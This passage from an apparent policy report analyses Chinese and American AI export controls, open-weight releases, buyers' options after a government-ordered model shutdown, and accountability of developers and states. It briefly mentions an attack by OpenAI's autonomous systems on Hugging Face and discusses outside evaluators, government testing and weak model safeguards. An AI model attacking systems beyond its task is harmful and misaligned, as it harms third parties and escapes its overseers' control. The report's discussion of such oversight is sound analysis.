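China controls open-weight releases much less strictly than the risk would suggest. They need only an automatic licence, which in most cases lets a company export as soon as it has declared what it is exporting. Alibaba would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model on the servers of one bank in Jakarta, but an automatic one would be enough to publish the same weights for everyone, including the bank. The private installation faces the stricter rule even though Alibaba could at least require the bank to guard its copy.

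This exception is also odd as a way to protect technology, since publishing a model gives it to every foreign competitor at once. The most likely explanation is commercial. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a news article reposted by ChinaTechNews, reports that Chinese models have won users abroad because developers can download and adapt them cheaply. MOFCOM says it wants to support open-source development, and requiring an ordinary licence for every release would have left foreign developers unsure whether they would get the next version.

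### Registering an export

The draft catalogue is not binding until it becomes final, but a separate rule took effect on the day MOFCOM published it. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies. The rule also covers exports that had begun by 16 October but were not yet complete.

Under the announcement, a company has to register in four situations:

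- It transfers ownership of the technology abroad.
- It licenses the technology for use abroad.
- The technology's owner or actual controller becomes a foreign entity.
- MOFCOM notifies the company that it must register.

The third situation would cover a sale like Manus's to Meta. The fourth resembles the American is-informed letter because officials can extend the requirement to cases they did not list, but it requires filling in a form rather than getting a licence.

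On 22 October, six days after the rule began, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two of China's best-known AI developers, had completed registration. Cailian Press (财联社) adds in *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) that MiniMax's registration covers "some recently released and forthcoming models", for both open release and licensing abroad.

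Foreign reports made this sound more significant. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) says that the companies had "won state approval", but the announcement requires registration and does not mention an approval step. People outside China were already using DeepSeek's models. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the CCTV-linked account as saying that AI companies could carry on with business "as usual".

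Registration does not involve testing a model for danger. A company mainly reports the exporter, recipient, destination, technology, intended use and expected value of the deal. The intended use is the closest of these to safety information, but a company can state it without testing the model. MOFCOM says the rule is meant to help it learn about demand for these exports, manage them better and guard against "potential export risks". Only the last of these aims could cover dangerous models, and the information on the form would not show whether a model is dangerous.

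The records could still be useful. If researchers found a serious fault in a model that MiniMax had licensed to ten foreign companies, MOFCOM would know whom to warn. MOFCOM also learns about some models before the public does, since MiniMax registered models it had not yet released. The records are little help with an open-weight model once it has been released, because nobody has a list of the people who downloaded it.

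Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best evidence that registration does little to restrain a dangerous model. The company published the model's weights in November, while the registration rule was in force and just after MOFCOM had proposed restricting AI that finds software vulnerabilities. The model had some of the strongest hacking skills in the world and had roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. Once its weights were published, China could not recall them.

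Customers may also mistake registration for a safety check. An analyst at a Chinese brokerage told Cailian Press that registration would help foreign buyers trust Chinese models. The founder of a start-up that sells abroad called it a template for the whole industry, because small companies had previously had to guess where the legal limits were. The founder has a good point about legal certainty, but buyers can't tell from a developer's registration whether its model will help a criminal.

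### Safety, secrecy or leverage?

MOFCOM first points to the malware ban to argue that its controls serve safety. According to Xie and Huang, the spokesperson warned that the banned technology could be used against government systems and critical infrastructure, and that "non-state actors or malicious entities" who obtained it might harm "the common security of mankind" as well as China. In Chan's translation, the ministry also says it wants to ensure "that AI remains under human control".

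These concerns have some basis. Outside AI, the draft would ban the export of techniques for genetically modifying dangerous microbes and for strengthening their traits by growing them through many generations, which are among the strongest candidates for export control. The distinction between hosted models and customers' copies also reflects a real difference in risk.

The rest of the list is much harder to explain as a safety measure, because it covers solar manufacturing. Alongside the malware tools, officials would ban the export of methods for making a promising new kind of solar cell and restrict plants that can make at least 30,000 tonnes of polysilicon a year. Global Times says that Chinese companies lead the world in the banned solar technology, and CSET similarly reads the 2025 additions on battery materials as a sign that China is confident of its lead.

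Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that updating the catalogue helps keep cutting-edge technologies from being "cherry-picked" by foreigners for their own use. The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026) describes a study, published in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, on how to choose technologies for export restrictions in areas where China is ahead. The study is not government policy, but its reasoning fits the draft well.

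MOFCOM's spokesperson said the ministries would remove technologies from the catalogue once they were outdated or no longer advanced. That test suits a government protecting its technological lead, but a safety list would need a different one, because an old virus-writing tool can still do damage. The plan makes some sense for safety too, since withholding an ability does little good when anyone can get it elsewhere. But a technology that is no longer advanced may still not be freely available, and officials would need to check that it is before removing a hacking tool from the list.

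Outside observers mostly see the draft as a competitive move. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes it as China's latest attempt to limit transfers of tools it considers vital in its contest with Washington. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told Chan that it could be a response to Western countries' own sovereignty requirements. MOFCOM denies targeting any particular country and calls the revision routine. It has revised the catalogue several times since 2001, but never before with 23 AI entries at once.

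Safety appears to be a real but secondary aim of China's controls. A few entries deal with misuse, but most protect state secrets or an industrial lead. The United States had similarly mixed motives in June, when Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence and officials talked about a faulty safeguard. China has at least published its proposal and invited comments before requiring licences.

Leverage is the hardest motive to judge, because it depends on what officials do later. An automatic licence is nearly harmless to foreign developers while it stays automatic, but it would require Chinese developers to go through the government before publicly releasing a restricted model. If relations with Washington got worse, MOFCOM could start refusing licences. Governments that had fine-tuned Chinese open-weight models would keep their copies but might not get the next version. MOFCOM has already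 offered easier exports for joint work among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed, so it clearly sees access to technology as a diplomatic tool.

The same step could make open releases safer. No existing American, European or Chinese review clearly requires developers to get approval before publishing weights. A licence for open releases could let MOFCOM stop a dangerous model before anyone downloaded it, but only if MOFCOM made the automatic licence depend on an independent test of the model's hacking ability and allowed enough time to run the test.

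## Selling models abroad while keeping control of them

Washington and Beijing both want foreigners to use their countries' AI models, but in 2026 both also looked for ways to block foreign access. These aims conflict, because a government that cuts off some foreign users gives all the others a reason to look for another supplier.

### The exporter's dilemma

The argument has four steps:

1. Foreign use brings the exporting country revenue, influence and a say in technical standards.
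2. The power to cut users off brings security, because the exporter can keep a dangerous model from an enemy or threaten to withhold a useful one.
3. Each use of that power gives other buyers a reason to leave.
4. An exporter that uses the power often will therefore lose the customers who made it valuable.

The first step has some support. Luong (2026) warns in *Two Loops*, a paper for the congressional commission on US-China economic and security relations, that American companies could keep a narrow lead in ability and still lose the global user base and their influence over standards. The second step holds for hosted models, as the June shutdown proved, but not for weights that are already public. Just Security objects to it more broadly, arguing that export controls may gain time but can't decide who leads in AI once innovation spreads through open-weight releases.

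The third step depends on what a buyer would lose by leaving. Roughly, it pays to stay with a foreign supplier as long as:

yearly advantage of the foreign model > yearly chance of a cut-off × loss from a cut-off

Suppose a Danish bank earns an extra $2 million a year by using the best American model instead of the next best, and a sudden cut-off would cost it $10 million. It should keep using the American model as long as it thinks the chance of a cut-off is below 20% a year. Now suppose the bank spends $500,000 a year on a weaker backup model on its own servers, which reduces the loss from a cut-off to $3 million. The advantage of the American model falls to $1.5 million a year, but the bank should now keep using it unless the chance of a cut-off exceeds 50%.

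If real buyers resemble this bank, exporters should welcome their customers' fallbacks. An exporter can still withdraw a dangerous model when customers have fallbacks, though its threats to withdraw a harmless one become weaker. A government that discourages fallbacks may therefore care more about leverage than safety.

Clear rules would also help exporters keep customers. A bank has little to fear if it knows it will lose access only for breaking a published condition. The June order came with no such condition and cut off allies along with everyone else.

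### The American AI Exports Program

The United States has a programme to sell its AI abroad. President Trump ordered it in Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it on 21 October, the order's 90-day deadline. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the programme aims to extend American leadership and make other countries less dependent on AI from adversaries. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) describes the rollout as delayed and sometimes confused.

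Companies apply in groups called consortia. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each group to offer a "full-stack" package with five layers: hardware and cloud services, data pipelines, models, security, and applications for uses such as healthcare or defence. The Commerce Department presumes the hardware has enough American content if at least 51% of its value comes from the United States.

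The rules on models are stricter. Americans must normally own and control at least 51% of the company that owns the model. A foreign company can supply a closed model only in exceptional cases, as a "National Champion Enterprise", and only in a package for its own country. A closed French model could therefore go into a package for France but not one for Morocco. A French open-weight model could go into either package if an American-owned company deployed and supported it. The department will not accept any open-weight model from a Chinese developer.

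The programme had received 78 applications from sellers by 6 July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that this was three times the internal estimate and that officials worried about having too few staff. The department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November, by which time it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence". American diplomats will offer the packages from a "menu", according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with a single deal without offering all five layers.

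No sale of a complete package seems to have been announced by early December. The largest recent deal is for chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) says that the department will authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, with up to 100,000 for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The announcement does not mention the exports programme, but it requires controls on physical and remote access and checks on customers, and BIS will monitor compliance. Even QAI's share is about 200 times the number of chips planned for training South Korea's A.X K2, so Qatar will get a great deal of computing power, but under continuing American supervision.

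Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, fear that the programme will approve deals that companies would have made anyway. Salesforce's place on the list is some evidence for this, since the company says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Priority in licensing and financing could still speed up such deals.

The programme does much less for a buyer worried about a cut-off, because none of its listed benefits guarantees the buyer continued access. A chosen consortium may get introductions to foreign officials, faster review of its export licences and referrals for federal financing, but the department does not guarantee it a licence. Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight* (2026) summarizes an argument by Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri that the programme's success will depend on meeting the demand for sovereignty,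 and that many countries want to define the term for themselves. They made that argument in April, two months before the June order gave buyers a much stronger reason to demand sovereignty.

The department also missed an easy opportunity for safety oversight. When choosing packages, it considers cybersecurity, export control and "other risk-mitigation considerations", but it does not specifically ask for tests of what the models can do or a way for foreign customers to report faults. A government that endorses a product could reasonably ask for both.

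### How China attracts users

Chinese companies have mostly competed by publishing weights and charging little for hosted access. Luong compares two models that had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index in January 2026. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, assuming three input tokens for each output token. Some of the difference may come from subsidies, since three Chinese regions have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half. Luong also points out that Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software, which keeps prices down.

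A company earns nothing directly from a free download. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares releasing free weights to Huawei's strategy in telecoms, because the developer can sell the technology around the weights and keep customers dependent on it. This is plausible for a customer that also buys Chinese cloud services. It is less plausible for one that runs the weights on American chips in its own building, because the Chinese developer then has little to sell and no service it can cut off.

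China's version of the dilemma is therefore mostly about future models. In a speech in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability". Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them. Others expected Beijing to choose control. Fedasiuk (2026) predicted on 1 October, in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, that the country's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable.

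So far that prediction looks premature. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after Beijing proposed its new export controls. But the proposal alone alarmed foreign users, so an exporter can evidently lose some trust without cutting anyone off. Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply, though it is not doing so.

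### What the adoption figures measure

In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) warns that the U.S. strategy of relying on frontier models may be losing ground to the cheaper, open alternative. Three sets of figures are relevant to this claim, and each measures something different.

The first comes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. In March 2026 it hosted more than 100,000 derivatives (modified versions) of Alibaba's Qwen models, more than of any other family, according to Luong. This is good evidence that developers like working with Qwen, but it is a poor measure of how many people use the derivatives. A derivative used in schools across a whole country would count the same as an experiment abandoned the day it was made.

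OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, measures use more directly. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that the four most-used models on OpenRouter in the week before 16 June came from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi. The ranking excludes customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and anyone who runs a model on their own machines. Developers who use OpenRouter can easily switch between models, so they are probably more sensitive to price than a bank with a long contract.

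National projects are a third measure, and they show a different pattern. More than half of the projects in the CNAS index that disclosed a base model had used Meta's Llama. Consensusdrift counts six projects, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones, built wholly or partly on models from the French company Mistral. These figures cover few projects and reflect choices that developers may have made a year or two earlier.

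Together, the figures show that Chinese models are popular with developers who choose freely and watch their costs, but not that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total use or revenue.

### After the June shutdown

Most reports of the foreign response to the shutdown describe what people said they would do. Sung Kim, founder of the South Korean developer Upstage, said his country needed to become "as self-reliant as we can". Z.ai advertised its new open-weight model, GLM-5.2, as an answer to frontier models that "can suddenly become unavailable". Both companies stood to gain from the alarm. Paul Triolo and Neil Shah, two analysts whom Gordon quotes, had less at stake. Triolo expected governments and companies to explore models from outside the United States, including Mistral's and the better Chinese ones. Shah expected more use of Chinese open models and more home-built ones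 in the Middle East.

Japan, by contrast, suggested after the shutdown that it might turn to OpenAI. Its institutions had used Claude Mythos through Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Switching would protect Japan against trouble at one company, but not against another order from the US government.

The measured evidence of change is much weaker. Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% on the Monday after the shutdown, but the company had also just released GLM-5.2, and share prices reflect investors' expectations rather than customers' behavior. The OpenRouter ranking mostly covers the days before the order, so it can't show the order's effect. If anything, it shows that Chinese models were already attracting users on price. At the time, DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5.

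Better evidence would come from comparing the same foreign customers' spending on American models before and after June, with American customers as a control group. Without that, the best test is what buyers with real choices have signed since. Qatar agreed to take tens of billions of dollars' worth of American chips five months after the shutdown. The deal suggests that the shutdown did not drive an important customer out of the American system, but it doesn't prove that trust in American models survived, because chips that Qatar already has are harder to switch off than a hosted model.

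Many companies may not have reacted. In September, Haefner (2026) was still complaining in *AI's biggest risk is becoming a geopolitical dependency* that too many executives chose AI models without asking who controlled them.

### Five options for a buyer

A foreign government that worries about being cut off has five main options. The costs below are examples and do not all cover the same amount of work.

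| Option | Example of cost | Who can test and repair the model | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract for assured access | $50 per million tokens of output from Fable 5 | The provider; the buyer can test only the answers | The provider or its government |
| Foreign closed model in a local data centre | Tens of billions of dollars for Qatar's chips | The provider; the buyer can test the answers and may be able to log use | The buyer; a foreign state can block new versions and chips |
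| Downloaded open weights | About $1 million a year to run one copy of Kimi K3 | The buyer, as far as its skills allow | The buyer, for its own copies |
| Home-built model | $3.5 billion for South Korea's planned frontier programme | The state and its developer | The state |
| Model shared by middle powers | The same total, divided among the partners | Every partner with access to the weights | Whoever the partners' agreement names |

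Contracting with a provider is the cheapest way to use a frontier model. The contract can include useful terms, such as notice, compensation and access to the provider's test results, but it cannot bind the provider's government, so Anthropic's contracts did not protect its foreign customers against Lutnick's letter.

A buyer that hosts a model locally controls the building but still depends on foreign chips. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. A Brazilian company therefore needs a US licence to import advanced chips for its own data centre, while an American company building one in Brazil may not need one. The rule took effect three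 days after the Commerce Department, which oversees the bureau, named the consortia that will sell American AI abroad. Diversion to China is a real problem, but the exemption also steers these countries towards American-owned hosting.

South Korea's rental prices give a rough idea of what it costs to run downloaded weights. Renting about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for six months cost $30 million, or about $60,000 per chip per year. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, slightly more than eight B200s can hold in memory, so a buyer would probably need two eight-chip servers. At South Korea's price, renting those 16 chips would cost about $960,000 a year.

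A ministry could instead spend that sum on about 19 billion output tokens from Fable 5, ignoring input charges. That is nearly 7,700 tokens per working day for each of 10,000 officials, which is plenty for drafting letters but not for running AI agents all day. Self-hosting therefore makes financial sense mainly for heavy users, while others would be paying for privacy and independence.

The last two options cost far more and offer the most access for oversight, since the developer has the training records as well as the weights. A home-built model has the conflict of interest that comes with state ownership. Sharing a model could reduce that conflict because several governments would see the same test results, and none could easily hide a bad result from the others. But the partners would have to agree beforehand on who can order a shutdown and what happens to the weights if one of them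 leaves. The American exports programme would also be of little help to them, because it won't promote a closed foreign model outside its home country.

For most middle powers, the sensible choice is to combine a contract for the best hosted model with an open-weight model kept ready on domestic servers for services that must not stop. This resembles the Danish bank's arrangement and costs far less than building a frontier model.

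### Open weights as insurance

The case for open weights as a guarantee of sovereignty is that a government that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever happens in Washington or Beijing. Microsoft (2026) makes a similar case to Americans in an open letter, arguing that models anyone can download, inspect and modify give people more control over the technology they rely on. Microsoft rents out the computers on which many people would run these models, but its motives don't affect whether the argument is sound.

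A government that has its own copy of an open-weight model can keep using it if the supplier cuts off service, but the copy will fall behind newer models. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models. If its successors stayed closed, a government still using the same copy a year later would be about 458 days behind. It could instead switch to the best American open-weight model, which was 177 days behind. As long as American companies keep publishing at that pace, losing access to new Chinese models would set a buyer back by about 12 weeks.

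That loss is modest as long as developers keep releasing open models, which nobody has promised. Luong cites reports from late 2025 that Meta might keep its next flagship model closed. Consensusdrift warns that if Meta becomes more closed, many national projects will need a new model to build on. A buyer that can switch between Chinese, American and French models is much safer than one that has built everything on a single model family.

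A more serious gap in this protection is that a ministry can't compel the developer to fix faults in its copy of the model, and it has no contract to enforce. If the copy leaks personal data, the ministry can add filters, retrain the model or switch it off. It also can't recall copies that other people hold, so the model that protects its hospitals from losing access to AI may also help criminals attack those hospitals.

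The insurance also depends on hardware. A company in Jakarta can download Kimi K3 without permission, but it may need an American licence for the chips to run it. The Centre for Future Generations objects that uncritically adopting Chinese open weights just substitutes one dependency for another. This is slightly overstated, because a buyer can survive losing future versions much more easily than suddenly losing a service it uses every day. The objection applies better to a country that relies on Chinese weights and American chips, since it depends on both governments.

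### Proposals to restrict open weights

Open weights cannot be withdrawn once released, which makes them good insurance but also dangerous. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* observes that governments from Brussels to Beijing are promoting open models while leaving the risks largely unaddressed.

The most drastic remedy would be a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines whether a government could implement such a ban and how it would affect digital sovereignty. A ban in one country would leave existing copies in use and would not bind developers elsewhere. It would also take away open-weight models as the best protection against a foreign supplier cutting off access, which many governments have recently begun to fear.

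Tiered release is a more promising idea, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) includes it in a middle path alongside technical safeguards and preparing society for misuse. A developer might give a new model's weights to safety researchers first, then to organizations that defend important networks, and publish them only after the defenders had time to fix the vulnerabilities the model could find. Buyers abroad would still get a permanent copy, but a few months later. However, the delay helps little if a rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

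Brookings has published the strongest objection to restrictions in the United States, which calls policies that impede open-weight developers the "greatest single potential threat" to American leadership in AI. That seems exaggerated, since the strongest American models are closed and earn their developers a great deal of money. But there is a good argument behind it, which is that restricting American open-weight models today would push foreign buyers towards Chinese ones without keeping the most dangerous weights off the internet.

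That argument also supports publishing American models that are well behind the frontier. The exports programme allows open-weight models, so the Commerce Department could ask every consortium to install one alongside its hosted model, after CAISI had tested it for dangerous abilities. If a later order suspended the hosted model, a foreign hospital could still use the open-weight one.

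## Accountability and transparency under state control

If a government order cut off a foreign hospital's access to an AI model, the hospital's managers would want to know what was wrong with the model and whether the officials were right to act. The developer would have to answer the first question and the government the second, so a rule that requires more transparency from developers may still allow officials to give less explanation for their orders.

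### Two directions of accountability

People are accountable if they have to explain their actions to someone who can question them and impose consequences. A developer is accountable to the state if, for example, it must report its test results or pay a fine. The state is accountable if officials must justify their decisions to courts, legislatures or the public, and judges or voters can undo those decisions.

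The US review of new models makes developers more accountable and officials less so. Officials can examine an unreleased model under rules the public cannot see, and the developer has no formal decision to appeal. The review also makes it harder to assign blame for a bad release. Without it, OpenAI alone would have been responsible for launching GPT-5.6 with weak safeguards. After the review, the company could have pointed to the government's tests, and the government could have replied that the company made the decision.

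| Measure | Developer's accountability to the state | State's accountability to others |
|---|---|---|
| California's transparency law | Higher | Higher, because much of the material is public |
| EU AI Act | Higher | Mixed: courts can review fines, but most model reports stay private |
| US review before release | Higher | Lower |
| Commerce Department's June order | Higher | Lower: no published evidence or criteria |
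| Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon | Unchanged | Higher: officials had to show a judge their reasons |

A single rule can improve both accountability and transparency, as California's law shows. When a developer publishes a weak safety plan, residents can ask why the state did nothing about it. Both can also depend heavily on the courts. The public learned how thin the Pentagon's four-page justification was because Anthropic could sue.

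### The case for state control

State control goes further than regulation, because officials decide who may release or use a model. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. Only a state can make a developer disclose what it would rather hide.
2. Only a state can test a model against classified knowledge.
3. Only a state can stop a release that a developer wants to make.
4. Frontier models need oversight of all these kinds.
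5. Therefore frontier models should be under state control.

Developers' recent behaviour supports the claim about disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average score fell by 17 points in a year, to 41. Stricter indicators may explain part of the drop, but companies also cooperated less. Of those contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Six companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, scored zero for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size and architecture. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the paper behind the scores, suggests that major companies want to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to be very transparent.

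That is a good argument for compulsion, but a state can compel a company to publish information without controlling its model releases. If officials collect the same information in confidence, only they learn from it.

Classified knowledge matters most for nuclear weapons. Most AI researchers may not see the weapon designs they need to check whether a model's answers are right. Classified knowledge matters less for hacking, since private companies have much of the expertise. Amazon's researchers apparently needed no state secrets to find the fault in Fable 5. Where secrets are necessary, the state can give a few outsiders clearance to see them.

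The claim about stopping a release is the strongest. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, grades developers on safety twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Anthropic and OpenAI now endorse the option of a pause only if well-resourced rivals in several countries stop at the same time, on terms everyone can verify. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others, whereas a state can stop every developer in its territory at once. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement.

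To oversee AI safety, a state needs legal powers to demand information, run tests and stop releases, though it cannot stop developers in another country or recall published weights. The need for these powers does not justify broader state control. A food inspector can demand a restaurant's records, test its kitchen and close it without choosing its customers or keeping the hygiene rules secret. A legislature can likewise grant all of these powers over AI and still set conditions on their use.

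### The case against it

Opponents of state control worry mainly that secrecy hides mistakes, that discretion lets officials favour their friends, and that a state may not want to find or admit faults in its strongest models if it values them as assets.

Secrecy can make faults in a model more likely to go undetected. Suppose a government test and an independent test each miss a serious fault 20% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If the independent testers can see only the government's results, they will repeat its mistakes, and the combined miss rate will stay close to 20%.

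A recent example from a company shows how a public summary of a secret report can mislead. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had read the private version and calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but only someone with both versions could see how close the estimate was to 2. Governments also publish summaries of secret reports, often without an outside reader like METR who has seen both versions.

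Defenders of state secrecy correctly point out that companies also keep secrets and that some details would help attackers. These points justify withholding a working exploit, but they rarely justify withholding a plain description of the fault or of the rule officials applied.

There is concrete evidence of favouritism by officials. A judge found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and in June Lutnick could change his list of approved Mythos users at will. Companies choose favourites too, as defenders of state control can point out. Anthropic selected the first Mythos users itself, and Reddie notes that firms that control access have commercial incentives that may not match public aims. But a customer can usually try another company if one refuses, while a government can block that customer from every model it controls.

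The White House combined AI promotion and oversight in one ceremony on 29 September. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that President Trump and AI executives agreed on voluntary safety standards, including independent audits, and that Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres. He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

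Defenders of state control can fairly argue that a state has reason to test the models it relies on, since an army wants to find faults that would make a model fail in battle. But this does not give the state a reason to disclose what it finds. When the state is the user, even the developer may be unable to say what its model did. The Future of Life Institute's index reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic was questioned about his company's possible role in a US strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but said the use did not violate the company's limits because a human made the final decision.

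### What the ratings show

The institute's July index is the most recent broad comparison of developers' safety practices. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The table gives each company's overall grade and its grades in three of the areas.

| Developer | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Governance | Information sharing |
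|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | C+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | United States (parent company) | C | C+ | C- | B- |
| Meta | United States | D+ | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | United States | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F | D- |

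A developer's nationality is a poor guide to its grade on the index. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, the five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies average 0.74, while Mistral scores 0.33. But Anthropic scores 2.01 points higher than xAI, another American company, which is nearly twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages.

All three Chinese developers got an F for risk assessment, a grade that covers tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, bug bounties and other practices. Because the grade combines these, some of the three may still publish tests for dangerous capabilities. The institute also warns that it often cannot tell poor practice from poor disclosure. Its evidence ends on 3 June, before the export order against Anthropic and before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties for these models. Mistral's last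 place shows that Europe's rules had not produced a safe leading developer by then, but it is weak evidence of what enforcement might do.

None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, and the reviewers thought their grades largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. The reviewers described leaving extreme risks entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". China's numerical tests don't measure whether a model helps with hacking or biological weapons, so a company that does only what those tests require can leave these dangers unexamined. Strong accountability to the state can therefore weaken a developer's own judgment about what to check.

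The Stanford index is older but covers disclosure more closely. DeepSeek scored 32 out of 100 and Alibaba 26, although both publish weights. The American companies again did better on average, but two of them, xAI and the image developer Midjourney, had the lowest scores, at 14 each. IBM's 95 shows that a private company can disclose far more than its rivals do. The five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones, but Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were all in the bottom half. Publishing weights lets outsiders test a model, but it does not reveal how the developer trained it or what went wrong in the process.

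Neither index includes the state-owned developers of the Gulf, the South Korean teams or Switzerland's Apertus. There also seems to be no published count of how many Chinese or state-funded developers release tests for dangerous capabilities. The evidence on state backing is therefore limited to a few cases, and they conflict. Apertus is unusually open, while South Korea's science ministry would not publish its itemized scores. Scoring these models on Stanford's 100 indicators would be an easy way to learn more.

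### What government testers publish

The public has learned a good deal about Chinese open-weight models from tests by AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States, including that Kimi K3's safeguards are weak.

The public knows less about the most disputed American models. CAISI does not appear to have published its results on GPT-5.6, and the public learned of its favourable view of Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic. AISI and CAISI's predecessor were more open in late 2024, when they published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

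The difference could have innocent explanations. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so its testers owe the developer no confidentiality, whereas OpenAI can require testers to agree to confidentiality before it shares a closed model. A government tester should still withhold prompts that defeat a model's safeguards until the developer has fixed the problem. But the pattern is also consistent with a government trying to embarrass foreign rivals and protect domestic companies. That suspicion would be much easier to test if the government published the same kind of short summary for every model, including the main failures and whether the developer fixed them.

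### Outside assessors inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model from outside could not have caught the problem behind that summer's attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Government reviews shortly before release have the same weakness.

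#### METR at Anthropic

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants trusted outsiders to see that material and report their conclusions. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the announcement, says six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors.

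METR's first major result came on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

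METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that evidence had been redacted, and say whether its findings depended on that evidence.

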